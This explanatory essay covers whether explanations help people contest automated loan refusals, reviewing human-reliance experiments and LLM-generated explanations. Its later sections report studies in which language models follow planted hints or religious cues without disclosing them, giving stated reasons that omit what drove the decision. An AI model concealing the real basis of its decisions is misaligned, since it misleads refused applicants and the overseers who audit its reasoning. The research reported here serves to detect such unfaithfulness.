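Suppose software advises a loan officer on 100 applications and is right about 80. Without explanations, the officer follows the right advice 72 times and overrules the wrong advice 12 times, making 84 correct decisions. With explanations, the officer follows the right advice 74 times and overrules the wrong advice 10 times. The total is still 84, so the lender sees no change. But an applicant whom the software has wrongly refused now has a 50 per cent chance of having the refusal overturned, down from 60 per cent.

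A later experiment, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), found a similar trade-off when people could question the software in conversation. It scored separately how well participants followed right advice and how well they resisted wrong advice. Those who trusted the system more, or found its explanations more useful, were better at following right advice but worse at resisting wrong advice, so their decisions were no more accurate overall. Their stronger sense of understanding partly explained why they relied on the system too much.

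### Making people think first

If people accept advice because an explanation makes it look well founded, they might do better by forming a view before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports a test of this idea with 199 people. They picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

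Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of them also got a warning when the AI was unsure. Others had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to get it. The paper calls these last three designs cognitive forcing functions. A control group had no help from AI.

| Share of answers about the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
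| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Thinking first reduced the share of people who followed wrong advice from 64 to 48 per cent, a small to moderate effect (d = 0.36, the difference measured in standard deviations). Overall accuracy did not fall. But people with no AI found the right ingredient far more often than those who thought first on the meals that the AI got wrong, so the pause only partly undid the harm of the bad suggestion.

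Every group that got advice could also get the explanation, so the experiment measured the effect of the timing of advice but not what the explanation added. Participants also found the designs that made them think to be more complicated. A lender that asked its staff which screen they liked best might therefore choose the one that lets the most mistakes through.

A lender could easily make this change by having a loan officer read the file and record a provisional decision before seeing the score of 4. This would also create evidence of human involvement, which Uber lacked in the Amsterdam case. It would not help with the repaid debt, because the error is in the file itself.

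### Explanations with nothing in them

In a well-known experiment, the psychologist Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library copying machine to let someone go first. When the request was small, 60 per cent agreed if they heard no reason, and 94 per cent agreed if the person said they were in a rush. If the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93 per cent agreed.

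In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) used a mock-up of a nutrition app to test how empty explanations affect trust. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

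Two of the ten people without explanations said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those with empty explanations and ten of those with real ones. Eight people in each group that received explanations thought they had the right scope and content. Nobody without explanations chose the salad the app recommended for lunch, but four people in each of the other groups did.

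The groups were so small that the researchers described these results without testing their significance. The difference in the number of people who expressed trust, two against nine, is hard to attribute to chance. The choice of salad is weaker evidence. If four of the 20 people in the first two groups would have chosen it whatever they saw, chance alone would put all four in the same group about one time in eleven.

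Other experiments suggest that people do not accept just any explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), participants had to tell winning Eurovision songs from losing ones with an AI's help. Some got bogus explanations, which sound plausible but don't reflect how the AI works, and fewer of them followed the AI. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants who saw weak explanations of how software classified images underestimated its accuracy.

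The difference may arise because people can check an explanation against an image or a song. The app's users could not tell whether "the algorithm takes them into account" was a good reason, and refused applicants usually cannot judge the reasons they are given either. The findings on trust are therefore most worrying for letters like "You did not meet our criteria", which American and European law already treat as inadequate. Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, because the mere presence of an explanation may increase trust, whatever it says.

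### Four results that researchers can measure

Many disagreements about whether explanations work arise because researchers measure different outcomes. An applicant can feel informed without understanding the decision, understand it without doing anything useful in response, or contest it unsuccessfully.

| Result | How to test it on a refused applicant | Where the experiments above come closest |
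| --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling informed | Ask whether they understand the refusal | Binns and colleagues, Yurrita and colleagues, Eiband and colleagues |
| Understanding | Ask what their score would be without the debt | *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* |
| Acting better | See whether they take a step that gets them a loan | Bansal and colleagues and *To Trust or to Think*, for operators only |
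| Contesting successfully | Count the wrong refusals that the lender reverses | None |

In their review, Rong and colleagues found that explanations improve people's sense of understanding, but have mixed effects on their understanding when researchers test it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, people who did better on a test of which features mattered also made better decisions, whereas people who merely trusted the system more did not.

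Trust is an even less reliable guide. Rong and colleagues report that about half of the studies on trust found that explanations raised it. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, likewise reports that explanations raise trust only in some settings. More trust is an improvement only if the software deserves it. Newer work such as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore also considers whether people rely on advice when they should.

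By the 97-study review's classification, 31 studies measured trust, 22 measured people's own sense of understanding, 25 tested their understanding and about 20 measured how well people and software performed together, with some studies counted in several categories. The review has no category for whether people successfully contested a decision. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a newer review of 100 user studies, covers systems such as search engines and recommendation tools, where there is often no decision to contest.

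Many explanation methods are never tested on people. Rong and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of projects that evaluate explanations involve people. According to the title of a paper cited in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), under 1 per cent of all explainable AI papers validate explainability with humans. The two figures are compatible because many papers propose a method without evaluating it.

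Real decision subjects are even rarer in the experiments described here. All 325 people in the first experiment by Binns and colleagues judged invented cases, and only a quarter had ever applied for a loan. The 267 people who read about Kim also had nothing at stake. Invented cases let researchers change one thing at a time and spare people a real refusal. But someone reading about Kim can't recognise a wrong debt figure as a real applicant might, because Kim's debts are invented.

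### A trial with real refusals

To find out whether explanations help people correct mistakes, a lender would have to send different letters to real applicants and follow what happens. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people a year. It could send its ordinary letter to half of them, chosen at random, and send the rest a page that gives the figures on file, their sources and how to correct them. Both versions would have to meet the legal minimum.

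The main outcome should be the number of refusals that the lender reverses within 90 days because the person proved that the file contained a mistake. The employees who handle these requests should not know which letter a person received, or they might treat the two groups differently. Because the lender assigned the letters at random, both groups should contain about the same number of wrong files, so the lender can compare the letters without first finding every mistake.

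If 5 per cent of the files are wrong, each group of 5,000 contains about 250 people with a wrong file. Suppose the lender reverses its refusal for 10 per cent of these people when they get the ordinary letter and 20 per cent when they get the new page, which makes 25 reversals in one group and 50 in the other. A trial of this size would detect this difference about four times in five. A trial with 200 people would almost certainly miss it, since each group would contain about five wrong files.

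To find out how many mistakes nobody reports, the lender could also have an independent auditor check a separate random sample of refused applications against bank records and receipts. The lender should immediately correct any mistake the auditor finds, because it would be wrong to leave someone without a loan for the sake of the research.

The trial should also count hopeless complaints, because a page that prompts many of them wastes both applicants' and the lender's time. Among applicants the lender was right to refuse, the researchers could count how many get a loan within a year and keep up the repayments. They should also ask all applicants how satisfied they were and whether they felt they understood the decision, to find out whether the letter people prefer also leads to more corrections.

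One lender's results might not apply to a suspended driver or a rejected job applicant, who may have no receipt to send. Lenders may also be reluctant to run a trial that counts their mistakes, so a regulator might have to require it. The trial would cost little, because the lender already sends the letters and records what happens next.

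## Explanations written by language models

A lender could have a large language model write a separate page of explanation for each refused applicant. These models, which are also used in chatbots, generate text piece by piece from patterns learned from vast amounts of writing. They can turn figures into plain sentences, adjust them to the reader and answer questions. If the page mentions a €10,000 debt, the applicant can reply at once that they have repaid it.

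A language model generates a reason the same way it generates any other sentence, and nothing in that process ensures that the reason matches what determined the decision. How much this matters depends on the model's role. It may explain a decision made by fixed rules, put another system's feature attributions into words, or make the decision and then justify it.

### A true reason and a second refusal

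When a decision follows fixed rules, anyone who has the rules can use them to work out why a request failed and to check an explanation of the refusal. Arunkumar V (2026) tested 20 language models this way in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, using seven rule systems. Four control access to software, and three determine eligibility for American food assistance, public housing and student aid. In the basic test, a model received an invented request, the rules and the refusal, and had to explain the refusal in two to four sentences.

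In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough to exclude it. Google's Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the right regulation. If the family brought its assets below the limit and applied again, it would be refused again, this time because of the home.

The same could happen with a loan. Suppose the invented lender also refuses anyone whose job contract ends within a year, and the applicant who scored 4 has three months left. The explanation "You scored 4 and we require 6" is true but leaves out the contract rule, so if the applicant finds another €10,000 of income and reaches 6, the lender will still refuse the loan. The omission also makes the decision harder to contest. If the lender has the wrong end date for the contract, the applicant won't find out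 until the second refusal letter.

Arunkumar V calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, without the person having to ask for something else. A single reason is recourse-valid only if it shares a fact with every other reason. If one rule excluded people with debts and a short credit history, and another excluded people with debts and a short contract, clearing the debts would deal with both. The reasons about the score and the contract share no fact, so the letter must mention both. In six of the seven systems, no single reason was enough for at least 95 per cent of the refusals that had several reasons.

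When a refusal had several reasons, the 11 small models gave recourse-valid explanations between 23 and 70 per cent of the time. Five leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did so 92 to 99 per cent of the time. When a refusal had four or more reasons, the commercial models averaged 84 per cent and the small models 12 per cent.

Checking whether an explanation's stated reason is correct does not show whether acting on the explanation would work. Gemma-3-12B gave a correct reason in 88 per cent of its explanations, but only 23 per cent were recourse-valid, meaning that acting on them would work. Across all 20 models, correctness was no better than chance at identifying recourse-valid explanations. Language models used as judges also failed to identify them when asked whether the reasons were true. The best judge, GPT-6 Luna, did far better when asked whether acting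 on the explanation would work. Given one recourse-valid explanation and one that was not, it would rate the valid one higher about 97 per cent of the time.

Gemma-3-12B's score rose from 23 to 84 per cent when the prompt asked for every rule behind the refusal. Asking what the person should change did not help any of the three small models that received that prompt. Giving those three models the full list of reasons, which an agency can compute from its own rules, raised their average score to 95 per cent.

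Even these figures overstate how useful the explanations are, because an explanation can be recourse-valid without suggesting the change that would work. Arunkumar V also had 13 models, 11 of them small, write explanations addressed to the applicant, and then applied exactly the changes the models proposed. Depending on the model, 8 to 56 per cent of the explanations contained advice that got the request approved.

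The requests were artificial combinations of facts, so these percentages do not measure how often real families get bad advice. In the three benefit systems, 45 to 86 per cent of refusals with several reasons were ones the person could not change, for example because of immigration status. The study did not measure whether the models' explanations mentioned this.

American lenders could have the same problem without using a language model. A lender that follows the CFPB's advice and stops at four reasons may omit a fifth that is enough for another refusal. In Europe, a letter that gave the score but left out the contract rule would describe only part of what the lender "actually applied", and the applicant could not contest the rule.

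### Turning attributions into sentences

A company whose model is too complex to describe directly may give a language model the SHAP values for a decision and ask it to write a letter explaining that decision. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five language models on this task, using 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets, including German loan applications. Each prompt contained the person's data and the three features with the largest SHAP values, and they compared the resulting text with those values.

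Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described whether a feature had helped or harmed the person 98.6 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 94.4 per cent of the time. The much smaller GPT-4o mini was correct 71.2 per cent of the time, and only 60.5 per cent on the loans. Most of the errors presented something favourable as a reason for the refusal. For example, having no checking account had counted in some loan applicants' favour, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. It also sometimes changed the facts, telling employees who had outside job offers that they had received few.

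Such mistakes can affect some groups more than others. In a Saudi dataset, GPT-4o mini nearly always reversed the effect of having one to five years' work experience, which was more common among women. It described the most important feature correctly for 37 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men. Hiding the employees' sex would not prevent this difference, because the experience figure triggered the mistake.

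The two most accurate models showed no such gaps, but Claude had a different problem. When it saw the race of law school applicants, its letters to 38 per cent of non-white applicants and 12 per cent of white ones included a statement that race or other personal characteristics had played no part in the decision. The letters had a 250-word limit, so these statements left less room for the explanation.

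A letter that cites a feature that counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal misdescribes how the company made its decision. Software can catch many such errors. The method in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts the values, directions and ranking stated in a text, compares them with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch.

A letter that passes this check is still no more reliable than the table it translates. If the lender's choice of comparison group gives the €10,000 debt a Shapley value of zero, a faithful letter would not cite the debt as a reason for the decision, and the check would count a letter that did as an error.

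Good prose may also leave readers no better able to use the information. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used language models as readers, gave them forecasts of a household's electricity use and asked how large the error in each was likely to be. Models given SHAP values and accuracy statistics chose the right range 41.7 per cent of the time. Those also given a well-written narrative did so 39.2 per cent of the time, which was not a significant difference. The narratives did not improve accuracy in any of five experiments, but the researchers report that they raised confidence, and that the presence of text mattered more than its content. People reacted similarly to the empty explanations in the nutrition app, but the forecasting result still needs testing on people.

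### When the model decides and gives its own reasons

A language model can also read the application and make the decision. Many models first generate a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then a shorter answer. Both are text the model generated, not records of its internal calculation.

Researchers test such reasoning by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often followed such hints without mentioning them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had followed 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

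In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. The exact rates are uncertain, since a second scoring method gave 82.6 per cent for the same cases. In a simple keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning passages mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did, and a refused applicant would normally see only the final answer.

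A lending model would take much of its evidence from documents, which may make omissions in its explanations more likely. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted signs of a person's preferences, such as their political views, and looked for answers that followed them. All 15 models tested were less likely to disclose that they were adapting the answer when the preference came from a retrieved document instead of the user's message. Disclosure also fell when the model had to infer the preference, for instance from emails.

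*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An incomplete account is not always false, but an applicant can't contest a factor that it leaves out.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such factors in loan decisions. They gave seven models pairs of invented applications that were meant to differ in only one respect. In one pair, the difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one application, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other, explaining that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

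Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It gave religion as a reason in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. Two Gemma models favoured formally worded applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points, and they too mostly did not mention the wording. The models date from 2025, and the software that edited the applications may sometimes have changed more than intended. Still, the refused applicant in that pair could check the debt ratio, find it correct and never suspect that religion had made the difference. A letter that gave only the ratio would not describe what was actually applied, since an application with the same ratio was approved.

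### Changing the file and running it again

Newer models still leave important factors out of their explanations. In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY had eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models match 100 invented clients with financial advisers. They also had each model name the three client details that had most influenced its choice. They then changed one detail at a time and ran each altered request three times.

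In an average of 57.6 per cent of responses, changing at least one detail the model had not named altered its choice more often than changing the weakest of the three it had named. This is a strict test, because each client had 18 details and a single such omission was enough for a response to fail. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) instead compared language models' reasons for credit decisions with SHAP values computed for the same models, and treated a mismatch as a warning sign.

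Asking a model what would have changed its decision cannot replace this kind of test. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested the changes that models proposed by giving the altered case to the same model in a new conversation, where it could not see its first answer. The changes often failed to alter the decision or went much further than necessary. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar test of ten open-weight models, and Arunkumar V cites it as evidence that larger models do better.

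A lender that can run the altered case does not need to ask for a prediction of the result. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Would this change your answer?*, although they trained models to predict such results. To investigate an odd answer, their software edits the prompt and collects many responses to each version. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after two variables had been renamed. A full investigation with 5 to 15 edits costs about one or two dollars. The software also writes an explanation of its findings, but the researchers rely on the counts because they expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong.

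Repeated runs matter because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If a model refuses the loan applicant in 90 of 100 runs with the €10,000 debt on file, and in 20 of 100 without it, the lender can truthfully write that the debt made a large difference. In this example, the model also approves the application in 10 of the 100 runs with the debt on file, which is a good reason for an employee to review it.

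The Bayreuth court recognised that changing one detail at a time can miss the cause. In the housing case, neither the assets nor the home would seem to matter until the tester changed both. With 18 details there are 153 pairs to try, and some decisions depend on three or more details together.

### What a lender can show

A lender can show most about how it reached a decision when a formula makes the decision and a language model only puts the result into words. If an applicant asks a chatbot what their score would be without their debt, the chatbot should run the formula with the debt set to zero and report the result, instead of generating its own answer. Using the formula this way establishes which rule led to the refusal, but not that the rule is fair or the figures are right. A language model may even have caused an error in the figures, if the lender used one to read the debt from a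 scanned bank statement.

If a language model makes the decision, the lender should record the application, the instructions, every document the model retrieved, and the model's exact version and full output. This record can show whether the model's input included the receipt for the repaid debt. It can't show whether the receipt affected the decision, but someone can use it to rerun the case later if that version is still available.

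Rerunning the model can show that an input made a difference, but only if someone thought to change that input. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limit. A difference between groups, such as the one between religions, shows up only if the lender or a regulator tests many applications.

Under the CJEU's standard, a lender should therefore tell the applicant that a language model made the decision, which data the model was given, and what happened when the lender changed those data, rather than simply pass on the model's own explanation. Even this may not be enough, because the lender could prove that the debt mattered in this case and still be unable to state the principle the model applied to it. The same debt might count differently in the next application. A lender that has to explain its refusals would do better to use the formula to make the decisions.
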